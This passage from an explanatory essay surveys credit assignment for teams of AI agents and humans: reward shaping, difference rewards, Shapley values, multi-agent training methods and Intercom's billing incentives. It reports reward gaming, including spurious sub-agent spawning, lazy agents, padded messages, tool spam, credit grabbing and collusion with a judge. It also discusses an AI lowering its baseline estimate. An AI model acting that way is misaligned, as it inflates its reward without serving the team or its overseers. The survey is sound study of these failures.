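Ng and his coauthors traced such bugs to the form of the extra reward. They instead give each situation a value, called its potential, and base the extra reward only on changes in that value. Suppose having the ball is worth 10 and not having it is worth 0. In the simplest version, where later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent gets 10 when it reaches the ball and loses 10 when it leaves. Fifty touches then earn no more than one, because the agent must lose 10 before it can gain 10 again. The agent still gets an early hint that the ball matters, and they proved that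 extra rewards of this form don't change which policy is best.

Developers can also make the reward for progress too small to be worth pursuing for its own sake. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), robots trained for one-on-one soccer received a reward with a weight of 1,000 for a goal and 0.05 for speed toward the ball. A robot would have to move toward the ball at a speed of 1 for 20,000 time steps to earn as much as it would from a single goal.

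Both remedies are harder to apply to an AI that writes reports. A soccer simulator tracks the ball's position at every moment, but nobody has a reliable measure of how close a half-written report is to being a good one.

### Sub-agents opened for a bonus

Language models have their own version of touching the ball. Moonshot ran into it while training Kimi K2.5, the model that directs a group of AI sub-agents. At first, the directing agent tended to do everything itself. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot therefore gave it a reward with three parts:

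reward = λ₁ × (bonus for opening sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-tasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first bonus encourages what Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism", in which the agent opens many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. The second bonus is meant to prevent this by rewarding completed sub-tasks. It can't fully do so, since an agent could open twenty sub-agents and give them trivial tasks that they all finish. Moonshot reduced both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the final result counted by the end. It hasn't published the schedule for this reduction.

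Moonshot also changed its measure of time to "critical steps", which are the directing agent's own steps plus, at each stage, those of the slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents take 10 steps each in parallel and the directing agent takes 1, the stage counts as 11 critical steps. Adding five idle sub-agents leaves the total at 11, so they bring no benefit. Dividing the same work into parts of 28, 1 and 1 steps raises the total to 29. The measure therefore rewards dividing work evenly, but it doesn't penalize idle sub-agents, even though somebody pays for their computing.

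Zhang describes the first bonus as a reward for genuine speedup, but Moonshot's own report calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating sub-agents. The difference matters because running more agents doesn't reliably save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured both the number of agents and the time saved for several models that directed sub-agents. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The result shows why a bonus for the number of sub-agents would be a poor way to reward speed, though it doesn't show any model chasing such a bonus, since these models were following prompts during a test.

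Spurious parallelism is one of five failures in Zhang's catalog, all from teams made up only of AI agents. The evidence for the five is uneven. Zhang writes that published work has reported all of them and directly measured at least two, but doesn't say which two.

| Failure | How the agent earns reward | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious parallelism | Opens sub-agents that do nothing useful | Moonshot names it but gives no figures |
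| Lazy agent | Contributes almost nothing and shares the team's score | Zhang and colleagues measured it in pairs that solve math problems |
| Padded messages | Writes longer messages to please a judge | Zhang reports it from debates between agents, without figures |
| Tool spam | Calls tools it doesn't need | Zhang reports it without figures |
| Collusion with the judge | Drifts together with a judge from the same model family | Zhang describes it, and cites tests that can detect it, without figures |

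Spurious parallelism, padded messages and tool spam come from rewarding visible activity. These problems are plausible, and developers have designed rewards to avoid them, but Zhang's survey doesn't establish how common they are or how much harm they do.

*ParaVT* (2026) measured a related failure in a single model, not a team. It trained the model to answer questions about videos with the help of tools. Under ordinary training, the model's average tool use fell from 2.5 to zero within seven steps. A penalty for skipping tools kept the model calling them but did little else, and its score for following the required output format stayed low. With the full training method in *ParaVT*, the format score rose to 0.41, while tool use settled between 0.1 and 0.5, far below where it began.

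### Rewarding a tool call only if the task succeeds

The usual fix for tool spam is to make the reward for a tool call depend on the final result. Zhang gives two examples of systems that do this, MATPO and Agent Lightning. Suppose solving a task earns 1 and each tool call earns 0.1.

| What the agent does | Every call earns 0.1 | Calls earn 0.1 only if the task succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails after 20 pointless calls | 2.0 | 0 |
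| Succeeds with 2 useful calls | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Succeeds with 2 useful calls and 18 pointless ones | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The condition stops rewarding the agent for calls made on tasks that fail, but still rewards it for unnecessary calls on tasks that succeed. The 18 pointless calls are credit grabbing, because the agent is rewarded for a result it would have achieved without them. A cap on the bonus would limit the damage, but to reward only the calls that helped, the engineer has to know whether the task would have succeeded without each one.

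The repair also brings back some of the team-score noise that local rewards avoided, because a well-chosen search now gets no reward if another agent later ruins the answer. Zhang suspects that adding more detailed rewards generally makes the signal clearer but gives agents more ways to cheat. In Zhang's survey, reported gains tended to be smaller for methods with many detailed rewards than for methods with few, but the tasks and baselines differed, and Zhang treats the pattern as a hypothesis.

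### Customer service billed by the resolution

Intercom's fee for Fin, its customer service AI, is a commercial example of last touch in a mixed team. The fee depends largely on what happened last in a conversation, and Intercom's terms are detailed enough to show the consequences. The table gives the fee under the terms as of November 2026.

| How the AI's part ends | Fee |
| --- | --- |
| Fin gives an answer and the customer goes silent | $0.99 |
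| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer goes silent | None |
| Fin transfers the customer under a procedure the client designed to end that way | $0.99 |
| Fin transfers the customer under the client's general escalation rules | None |
| The customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect information first, and the customer goes silent | $0.99 |
| Fin answers a question by phone and the call then drops for any reason | $1.99 |

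The fifth row is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same terms, under which a client pays nothing if the customer explicitly asks for a person at any point.

The incentives described here are inferred from these terms. Suppose Fin is unsure of the answer and can either try one or make an ordinary transfer. If the customer has a probability p of asking for nothing more after the attempt, trying earns Intercom $0.99 × p on average, and transferring earns nothing. Trying therefore pays better whenever p is above zero, whether customers leave because the answer helped or because they gave up. Guessing also pays better than asking a clarifying question if the customer is about to leave, even though the question might have led to a better answer.

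A similar incentive exists in sales. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospect as meeting the client's criteria and routes them to a meeting or trial, but $0.99 when it turns the prospect away. The client writes the criteria, which limits how loosely Fin could apply them.

Intercom works against these incentives by not charging when a customer shows frustration, asks for a person or comes back for more help. A supplier that collected fees for useless answers would also risk losing the client, whereas the soccer agents that vibrated next to the ball faced no such penalty.

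Zendesk, which also sells AI agents for customer service, has a stricter rule on transfers. Under its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the client pays only if the AI resolves the request without any escalation to a person, and a language model checks the conversations marked as resolved. The check makes it harder to earn a fee when a customer gave up. But a well-prepared handoff to a human colleague earns nothing, as under Intercom's old terms.

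The human members of the team can lose credit too. In May 2025, a client posting as bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of conversations for *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, but the client counted 9 of those as unsolved. That leaves 7 resolved out of 40, or 17.5%, although the post gives 12.5%. The sample is small and was judged by an unhappy customer. Intercom had announced at an event that month that a reply from a human colleague would cancel the charge, but its staff corrected this in the same thread.

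bosbeest objected less to the money than to the statistics, because there was no apparent way to change the "resolved by Fin" label by hand. When a colleague solves a problem after Fin's answer and the customer never asked for further help, the client's reports credit the solution to Fin. A manager who used those reports to decide how many people to employ would be undercounting the work the people did.

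## Rewarding each member for the difference it makes

To find out what the AI added to the bus report, a manager could ask what the report would have been worth without it. A member's marginal contribution is the team's result with that member minus its result without that member. If the analyst alone would have produced a report worth 50, and the two together produced one worth 100, the AI's marginal contribution is 50. On this view, credit should depend only on marginal contribution.

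This rule removes most undeserved credit. A salesperson earns nothing for phoning a customer who has already decided to buy, because the call changes nothing. A search that turns up nothing new also earns nothing, as does a useless answer to a customer who then solves the problem alone. A member who makes things worse gets negative credit even when the team succeeds, which can't happen under a team reward.

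Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, also argue that, in a team of language models, an agent that repeats a teammate's work should earn almost nothing, and an agent that sabotages a teammate shrinks the result that its own credit comes from. Their paper is a theoretical proposal without experiments, and both arguments depend on how one calculates the team's result without that agent.

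### The difference reward

The difference reward turns marginal contribution into a training reward. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, give a formula that amounts to

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

where z is everything the team's members did, i is the member receiving the reward, and G is the team's score.

Suppose the AI can write either of two drafts, A or B, while the analyst's work stays the same. Its reward for A exceeds its reward for B by

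[G(A) − G(without the AI)] − [G(B) − G(without the AI)] = G(A) − G(B)

The subtracted term doesn't depend on which draft the AI chooses, because it is the score the team would get without the AI. Anything the AI does to raise its difference reward therefore raises the team's score by the same amount. In this respect the difference reward is as well aligned as a team reward.

A difference reward carries less noise from teammates than a team reward does. If the analyst has a bad week, the joint report might be worth 85 instead of 100, and the report the analyst would have written without the AI might be worth 37 instead of 50. A team reward would fall by 15, although the AI worked as well as ever. The AI's difference reward would fall only from 50 to 48, because the bad week lowers both values.

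Rewarding each member for the difference it makes aligns its interests with the team's only for changes it makes alone. Wolpert and Tumer show that when no agent can raise its own reward by changing alone, the team's score is at a critical point, such as a local maximum, which might not be the best score available. The analyst and the AI could settle on a mediocre division of chapters that neither can improve unless the other changes too. A team reward would have the same problem.

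### Choosing what to subtract

"Without the AI" can mean several things, and the choice affects how fast agents learn. In Wolpert and Tumer's bar puzzle, for example, when each of the 60 agents goes out once a week, a night with y visitors produces a total enjoyment of y × e^(−y/3). Three visitors produce 1.104 and four produce 1.054, so the fourth visitor's difference reward, compared with staying at home, is about −0.05. Under a team reward, the same agent would see the week's total fall from about 6.62 to 6.57 while 59 others were also changing their plans.

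Staying at home is a default action, and it was one of three baselines that Wolpert and Tumer compared.

| What the baseline assumes the agent did | Attendance figures needed | How well the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed at home | The night it went out | Well, but slightly worse when agents went out on more nights |
| Went out every night | The other six nights | Poorly when agents went out on few nights, well when they went out on six |
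| Spread one visit evenly over the week | All seven nights | Well in every version |

The second baseline fails when it is far from anything the agent would normally do. The third, an average action, stays close to normal behavior and was the least sensitive to how much the agents experimented. However, it requires somebody to collect figures for the whole week, whereas an agent can work out the stay-at-home version from the crowd it saw.

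Wolpert and Tumer's general version also blanks out whatever the agent influenced. For the bus report, an engineer would delete the AI's drafts and every passage the analyst wrote in response, then score what was left. The engineer wouldn't have to guess what the analyst would have written instead, and the reward would still be aligned because nothing that remains depends on the AI. But the remaining text would be worth much less than 50, since an analyst without an AI would have filled the gaps. This baseline can therefore be good enough for training and still badly overstate what the AI contributed.

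### Counterfactual baselines in policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods, now widely used to train language models, make each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps because the raw updates are noisy. Suppose an agent picks A or B with equal probability, and A earns 101 while B earns 99. Half the time, training pushes the agent toward A with a strength of 101, and half the time toward B with a strength of 99. The average push is 1 toward A, but each individual push is about a hundred times larger, and half of them favor B, the worse action.

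If we now subtract 100 from every reward, choosing A earns 1, which pushes toward A, and choosing B earns −1, which pushes away from B and so also toward A. The average push is still 1, and the noise is gone. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for teams in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. Subtracting the team's result without an agent leaves that agent's average update unchanged, provided the subtracted number doesn't depend on what the agent just did. This reduces noise only if the number is a better guess of the reward than zero.

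The best-known counterfactual baseline of this kind comes from COMA, a 2018 method. As Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *COSAC*, COMA trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the team's score for each action an agent could have taken while its teammates' actions stay fixed. It then compares the action the agent took with the average of the alternatives, weighted by how often the agent would choose each. This is hard to scale because the critic has to cover every joint action, and ten agents with four possible actions each have more than a million. Agents that write text have vastly more possible actions.

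This kind of credit is useless for setting pay. An AI that always writes excellent drafts receives zero credit on average, because the method compares each draft with the AI's own usual standard. The credit can be used in training to identify which drafts to encourage, but a manager can't use it to judge whether the AI was worth having.

### The Shapley value

The difference rewards for the bus report add up to more than its value. The AI's is 100 − 50 = 50 and the analyst's is 100 − 30 = 70, for a total of 120, because each reward includes the whole surplus of 20.

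The Shapley value avoids the double counting by considering every order in which the team could have formed.

| Order of joining | What the analyst adds | What the AI adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst first, then AI | 50 | 50 |
| AI first, then analyst | 70 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 60 | 40 |

Each row adds up to 100, so the averages do too. A member's difference reward is what it adds when it joins last.

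For a team N of n members, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out member i, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what S would produce by itself. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule has all four of the properties that *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) lists. The members' credits add up to the team's total. Two members who add the same amount to every group get the same credit. A member who never changes the result gets nothing. If a team does two jobs, a member's credit for both is the sum of its credit for each. Difference rewards have the last three properties but not the first.

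A total of 120 does no harm in training, but it is a serious problem for a manager with 100 to divide. The problem gets worse in other teams. If three people are all indispensable to a result worth 100, their difference rewards add up to 300. If two people could each have done the whole job alone, both get zero, because removing just one of them would not change the result. The Shapley value gives each of the three people 33.3 and each of the two people 50.

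The second case also shows that one of Yang and colleagues' arguments doesn't hold for the rule they recommend. An agent that duplicates a teammate's work earns nothing under a difference reward, but it gets half the credit under the Shapley value, because it would have been useful in the orders where it came first.

A bigger drawback for training is that the Shapley value isn't aligned with the team's score. In a team of two, the AI's Shapley value is the average of what it would produce alone and what it adds to the analyst's work. Suppose a new way of writing raises the value of the AI's solo report from 30 to 50 but makes its work harder for the analyst to correct, so the joint report falls from 100 to 90. The AI's Shapley value rises from 40 to (50 + 40) / 2 = 45, although the team has lost 10. Its difference reward falls by the same 10, from 50 to 40.

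Paying people their Shapley values partly avoids Holmström's problem of splitting a team's output. If two people produce e₁ + e₂, each person's Shapley value is what that person produced, so each has a reason to make the efficient effort. But the manager has to observe e₁ and e₂ separately, not just their total.

The manager also has to decide how many members the team has. If the manager counts the AI as two agents, a reader and a drafter, and producing the surplus of 20 requires both of them and the analyst, the analyst's share drops from 10 to 6.7, even though the report and the work behind it are the same.

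### The cost of removing everyone in turn

A team of n members has 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty one, so a team of ten has 1,024 and a team of twenty has more than a million. To find out what each group would produce, the team has to redo the job, often several times, because AI agents' results vary from run to run.

One shortcut is to draw some orders at random, build up the team in each, and average what every member adds. The estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Another shortcut, leave-one-out, needs fewer runs. It runs the full team once and then once without each member, which makes 11 runs for a team of ten. Leave-one-out is the difference reward under another name, so the credits are not guaranteed to add up to the total.

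How much this matters depends on the team. *Agent That Matters* examined MetaGPT, a system in which AI agents play the roles of a software company. On two sets of programming problems, the product manager was nearly indispensable, while the engineer in charge of testing added almost nothing or did harm. *Agent That Matters* reports that leave-one-out was a reliable substitute for the Shapley value in such hierarchical teams.

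*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a wider range of AI-only teams. The researchers used four to six agents at a time, few enough to run every possible group. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than the methods that evaluate many groups (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). Its ranking of the agents had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley ranking, depending on what the researchers did to each agent.

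On one benchmark of office tasks, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Two agents had the same role, and the second added nothing. Leave-one-out gave most of the team almost no credit, while the Shapley value reflected what the agents could contribute in smaller groups. An engineer looking for an agent to cut would want to know that the team can do without it, but it would be absurd to pay two equally able people nothing because either could replace the other.

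Contribution also differs from visible activity. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that compete for tasks by proposing strategies, which other agents judge as a jury. In the version without a shared memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value at every level of difficulty, though it didn't always win the most tasks. It also contributed as a juror, which a count of tasks won would not include.

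### Asking a model to imagine an absence

When running a team without one of its agents is expensive, a language model can predict the result instead, but the prediction may be wrong. *Agent That Matters* tried this with MetaGPT and found that the predictions didn't match the results of actually removing agents.

Lu and colleagues measured how often such predictions go wrong. An AI judge predicted whether a team would still complete its task without certain agents, and the researchers then ran the reduced team. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. In most of these cases, the judge predicted success but the reduced team failed, so the judge would have given the missing agents too little credit. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini and overestimated the reduced team more. Standard ways of improving a judge didn't reliably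 help.

The two studies disagree about whether imagined removal uses fewer tokens than real removal. *Agent That Matters* found that it used significantly more, while Lu and colleagues found that it used about a fifth as many on the Minecraft tasks. Either way, imagined removal is a poor basis for credit because it gives the wrong answer a third of the time or more.

Lu and colleagues also found that credit depends on whether an agent is removed or has its underlying model replaced. Removing agents gives most of the credit to coordinators, because the team can't run without one, while replacing their models spreads the credit more evenly. A manager deciding on a raise faces the same choice of comparison. The analyst on the bus report adds 70 compared with having no analyst, but 5 compared with a competent substitute who would have reached 95 with the same AI. Both numbers are correct, but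 they would lead to very different raises.

The credit a member deserves also depends on how success is measured. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind one agent at a time in a team of AI agents that gives medical opinions. Giving the specialist agent a different model slightly lowered the team's diagnostic accuracy but raised its medical ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain from any replacement. The original model therefore deserved credit for the team's accuracy but blame for its lower ethics score.

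### Three training methods for teams of language models

Several groups turned these ideas into training methods in 2026. All of the teams consisted only of AI agents.

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that divides up a question and workers that search the web or run code. One model with 8 billion parameters plays all the roles. The reward for each worker is

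0.9 × team result + 0.9 × worker's credit + 0.1 × share of valid tool calls

The team result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. To find a worker's credit, the method hides that worker's contribution, has the planner answer without it, and subtracts the new result from the old one. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits. This is a leave-one-out calculation, although the paper calls it a Shapley method.

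When an attempt succeeds and every tool call is valid, SHARP gives a reward of 1.9 to a worker whose removal would have caused failure. A worker who made no difference still gets 1.0, because SHARP keeps a team reward alongside individual credit. The closest comparison is MATPO, a similar system trained without individual credit.

| Benchmark | MATPO | SHARP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that need several facts (MuSiQue) | 47.00 | 50.76 |
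| General assistant tasks (GAIA, text only) | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| Finding answers by browsing websites (WebWalkerQA) | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| Combining facts from several documents (FRAMES) | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

SHARP came out ahead on all four, but not by much. The largest gap, on MuSiQue, amounts to seven or eight of the test's 200 questions. The abstract's 14% improvement over other multi-agent systems is an average that includes weaker systems, one of them untrained. Both kinds of individual credit seem to matter. On MuSiQue, crediting only the planner gave 47.60 and only the workers 48.00.

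The extra runs roughly doubled the training time for each batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question. Only 13% of its calls to workers changed a wrong answer into a right one, 4.4% did the reverse, and the rest made no difference to the result.

A difference reward measures how much a member changes the team's score, so it can penalize a member for being right if the score is wrong. *Who Deserves the Reward?* includes one example where the method works and one where it fails. In the first, a worker looked up a population share from 1931 and found the right figure, 92%, where the planner alone would have guessed 85%. In the second, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties didn't exist yet. Without the worker, the planner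 answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper lists this worker as harmful, so the answer key must have contained the anachronism.

CCPO, the method of Li and colleagues, works with two agents on math problems. A "thinker" writes some reasoning, and a "solver" reads it and gives the answer. The thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the result when the solver works alone. If the solver would have been right anyway, the thinker earns nothing, so it isn't rewarded for idling as it could be under a shared score. The same subtraction doesn't work for the solver, because a pair without a solver produces no answer. The solver's reward instead combines the pair's result with the solver's result alone.

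Li and colleagues compared CCPO with ReMA, the shared-reward system in which one of two agents became lazy. CCPO did better in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models. On the main test of 500 problems, it did better with every model, but by only 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points.

| Model | Test | Shared reward | CCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | MATH500 | 75.4% | 77.6% |
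| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | AMC23 | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | MATH500 | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | AMC23 | 25.0% | 35.0% |

AMC23 has only 40 questions, and Li and colleagues trained each system once, so the score differences on it could easily be due to chance. CCPO also had the benefit of extra computing for the solo runs. With a different training algorithm and another 7-billion-parameter model, training with the shared reward gave the higher score on MATH500, 87.0% to 84.4%.

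COSAC avoids the extra runs. Deshmukh and colleagues designed it for agents that work one after another and share one score. It fits a formula to a batch of ordinary attempts, treating the team's score as a sum of parts, one for each agent's action. It then compares each action with that agent's average alternative. Since an early action changes what later agents do, COSAC has the models generate likely continuations and scores them with the fitted formula instead of the real test.

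In a simulated game, Deshmukh and colleagues gave each method the same number of real scores to learn from. The table shows average regret during training, which is the shortfall from the best possible result, so lower is better. The C3 method finds each agent's effect by rerunning the work.

| Agents in the team | Shared reward | Rerunning the work (C3) | COSAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
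| 4 | 0.116 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.263 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

The shared reward did best with two agents, where a teammate adds little noise. This result is relevant to a team of one analyst and one AI. C3 did worst throughout because its reruns used up scores that the other methods used for learning.

Treating the score as a sum is risky whenever members depend on each other. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents each pick a number and score only if both numbers are odd or both are even. Neither choice is worth anything by itself, so the whole score is surplus. The additive version of COSAC had a regret of 0.144, worse than the shared reward's 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of actions reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084. The number of these terms grows quickly with the size of the team and the number of actions each member can choose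 from.

The results with language models are less decisive. Four small models answered ten science questions in turn. When the models were rewarded for agreeing on the right answer, COSAC finished at 0.910, compared with 0.838 for the shared reward. When each model scored for its own correct answer, COSAC learned slightly faster but finished lower, at 0.903 compared with 0.922. That difference is within the margin of error.

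On ten programming tasks, COSAC reduced regret by 61% compared with a shared reward. One task produced 81% of the gain in average reward, and excluding that task, the reduction in regret was 24%. In 22 of 30 runs, both methods ended with the same score. Precise credit mostly helped these teams learn faster, with only weak evidence that it improved their final scores.

### A person cannot run the job again

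SHARP, CCPO and COSAC can find or estimate what would have happened otherwise because every member of the team is software. In a mixed team, a human analyst who has already read the AI's drafts can't redo the work as if they hadn't seen them.

The AI's contribution is harder to measure than the analyst's. The analyst's difference reward is 100 − 30, and the engineer can find the 30 by running the AI alone on the same documents. The AI's difference reward is 100 − 50, where 50 is what the analyst would have done alone. Finding that number means having the analyst work without the AI.

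A city could estimate the 50 by choosing at random which reports its analysts write without AI. If the values of reports have a standard deviation of 20, twenty reports with the AI and twenty without would give the AI's average contribution to within about 12 points either way. That estimate would help the city decide whether to keep paying for the AI, but it would be a poor guide to the AI's contribution to any particular report, and few cities produce forty comparable reports. The baseline also shifts as analysts learn from the AI or get out of practice.

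An inaccurate baseline may do little damage in training. If the engineer assumes the analyst would have produced 60 instead of 50, the AI's reward for every draft drops by 10, and the ranking of the drafts stays the same. But a fixed baseline doesn't remove any of the noise from the analyst's good and bad weeks. To do that, the engineer has to predict the analyst's solo result from things like the topic, the deadline and the analyst's workload.

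Agogino and Tumer describe this compromise for systems in which an agent can't observe everything. The reward is an estimate of the score with the agent minus an estimate of the score without it. This reward is no longer guaranteed to be aligned, although good estimates make misalignment less likely. The danger is greatest when the estimate of the score without the AI depends on something the AI can influence, such as how many hours the analyst spent, because the AI could then raise its reward by lowering that estimate.

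When pay depends on measured contribution, any error in the manager's estimate of what the AI would have produced alone changes the analyst's pay. If the team produces 100 and the AI alone would have produced 40, but the manager believes 30, the analyst is credited with 70 instead of 60. No experiment has yet tested difference rewards or Shapley values as a way to pay people who work with AI.

### Whether credit should guide action

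A more basic objection is that people should try to get the best result, regardless of how much credit they get. Donors who want to do as much good as possible have argued about this on internet forums, mostly when discussing charities.

Defenders of the Shapley value start from a case like this one. Two donors have $1,000 each. A joint project needs both gifts and produces 15 units of benefit. Two smaller projects each need one gift and produce 10 units.

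| | Both fund the joint project | Each funds a smaller project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total benefit | 15 | 20 |
| Difference each donor makes | 15 | 10 |
| Shapley value for each donor | 7.5 | 10 |

Donors who want to make the largest difference would both prefer the joint project, even though it does less good. The differences they claim add up to 30, but the project's total is only 15. Using Shapley values to assign credit would favor the better plan.

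Critics reply that the Shapley value favors the wrong choice once one donor has committed. Suppose the first donor has already given $1,000 to the joint project. If the second donor joins in, the total is 15 and the second donor's Shapley value is 7.5. If the second donor funds a smaller project instead, the first gift is wasted and the total is only 10, but the second donor gets all the credit. A second donor who maximized its Shapley value would therefore choose the smaller project and waste the first donor's money. Rewarding the second donor for the difference it makes gives the right answer here, because joining adds 15 and the smaller project adds 10. Critics also ask why every order of joining should count equally when some were never likely to happen.

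Defenders of Shapley values reply that averaging over every order in which members could join removes the accident of who joined first, and that the values are for dividing credit after a decision. The two sides largely agree that, when deciding, everyone should maximize the total, and that nobody needs to calculate the shares to do so, because Shapley values add up to the total and maximizing their sum is therefore equivalent.

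The donors' first case is a weaker objection to difference rewards than it seems, because a donor who cared only about the total would have the same problem. Once both have funded the joint project, neither can do better alone, since moving one gift would cut the total from 15 to 10. They need to plan together, and no way of scoring them separately can replace that.

The advice to ignore one's share works for donors and perhaps for an analyst who cares about buses. An AI in training can't follow it, so the engineer has to choose a credit for the AI that rises only when the team's result does. That favors the difference reward for the AI, even in a city that uses Shapley values to divide a bonus among its staff.

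## Rewarding the AI for what its human partner gains

An AI trained on the value of the bus report has a reason to write any chapter it can write slightly better than the analyst, even one the analyst wanted to write. The analyst then learns less about the depots and may struggle when the council asks questions. A difference reward doesn't prevent this, because it also depends only on the report's value. The alternative is to reward the AI for human gain, which is how much better a person does at their own goals with the AI's help than without it. Suppose the analyst wants to be able to answer the council's 20 questions. The AI would get very little reward for a brilliant report that the analyst couldn't explain, but if the analyst could answer 12 questions without the AI and 17 with it, the AI would get a reward of 5.

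*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu et al., 2024) gives a simple example. An agent and a person stand on opposite sides of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The team succeeds when either of them picks up a coin. The agent can push the obstacle toward the person and take the coin, or pull it away and let the person take the coin. A team reward is the same in either case.

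### Gains in Honor of Kings

Gao's group at the Chinese company Tencent ran the clearest direct test of human gain with real people. They used Tencent's game Honor of Kings, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The researchers first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high MVP score, which rates individual performance, got more votes than winning. The players also wanted to take part in team fights, have highlights such as killing several enemies in a row, and collect resources.

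The training began with Wukong, a strong agent that had learned to win in all-AI teams. During training, a fixed AI model that plays about as well as the top 1% of human players took the place of the human partner.

In the first stage, this human model played alongside Wukong agents that were no longer being trained. A network learned to predict, from any situation in a match, the personal score the human model would go on to collect. This score rewards things like kills, assists, team fights and resources, and subtracts points for deaths. The researchers then froze the network and used its predictions as the baseline.

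In the second stage, the agent continued training and received credit for human gain:

Δ(s, a) = E[Gᴴ | s, a] − V(s)

Here s is the situation, a is the agent's action, Gᴴ is the personal score the human partner collects from then on, E is the expected value, and V(s) is the frozen baseline. Suppose the baseline is 6. If the agent escorts its partner into a fight and the partner can expect to collect 9, the gain is 3. If the agent wanders off and the partner can still expect to collect 6, the gain is zero, even if 6 is a good score.

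Another network learns the average positive gain for each situation, and training compares each action with that average. If the average is 2, the escort counts as +1 and wandering off as −2. The agent also kept its original reward for playing well and winning. Half of its training matches included only agents, so that it wouldn't forget how to win.

The baseline here is how well the person does with Wukong as a partner, not alone. Because Wukong competed with its partner for resources, an agent can be credited with gains just for interfering less than Wukong did.

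### The agent that followed its partner

Gao and colleagues also trained a third agent, which they rewarded with the person's raw personal score instead of the gain. In 10,000 simulated matches, this agent helped the human model achieve its personal goals, but followed it around for the entire match and won so rarely that the researchers left the agent out of the tests with people. A raw score credits the agent for everything its partner achieves, including what the partner would have achieved anyway. The agent trained on gains also followed its partner more than Wukong did, but mostly when it could help, and it learned to leave a valuable monster for its partner to kill.

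It is less clear why the raw score failed so badly. When the agent that followed its partner was trained, a baseline was also subtracted from the score. That baseline was the personal score the human could expect when playing with the current version of the agent. Neither baseline depends on the agent's action, so swapping one for the other leaves the average update unchanged and shouldn't by itself have stopped the agent from following its partner. Gao and colleagues also mention a filter that ignores actions without a positive gain. That would make a difference, but their printed formula for updating the agent omits it. Their comparison shows that the method as a whole beat a raw score, but not which part was responsible.

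The test with people included 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches, some with four Wukong agents as teammates and some with four agents trained on the human's gains, without knowing which type they had. The within-person design means that differences in skill between players can't explain the results.

| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with gain-trained agents | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with gain-trained agents |
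| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Overall rating of teammates (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Both groups improved on every personal goal with the gain-trained agents, and the weaker players did better on all four goals than the strong players did with Wukong. Players also preferred these teammates, although they earned an extra $2 for each win.

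Each group of 15 people played 300 matches, 20 per person. If half of those matches were with each kind of agent, the strong players won only eight fewer matches with the gain-trained agents, and the others won six fewer. Drops this small could easily be due to chance, but the far more numerous simulated matches also showed a slight drop, so the effect is probably real.

### Tutors that earn credit when a student improves

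Kills and assists are easy to count. The nearest equivalent for an analyst's understanding of bus depots is a test, and researchers have started to train language models on test results. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained AI tutors for mathematics. The tutors' student was another language model, which the researchers froze so that it couldn't learn between conversations.

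The student first attempts a problem 16 times without help, which sets the baseline. The tutor then discusses a different problem that has the same structure. Afterwards the student tries the first problem another 16 times, seeing only its own side of the conversation. If the student has improved, the tutor's gain is

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

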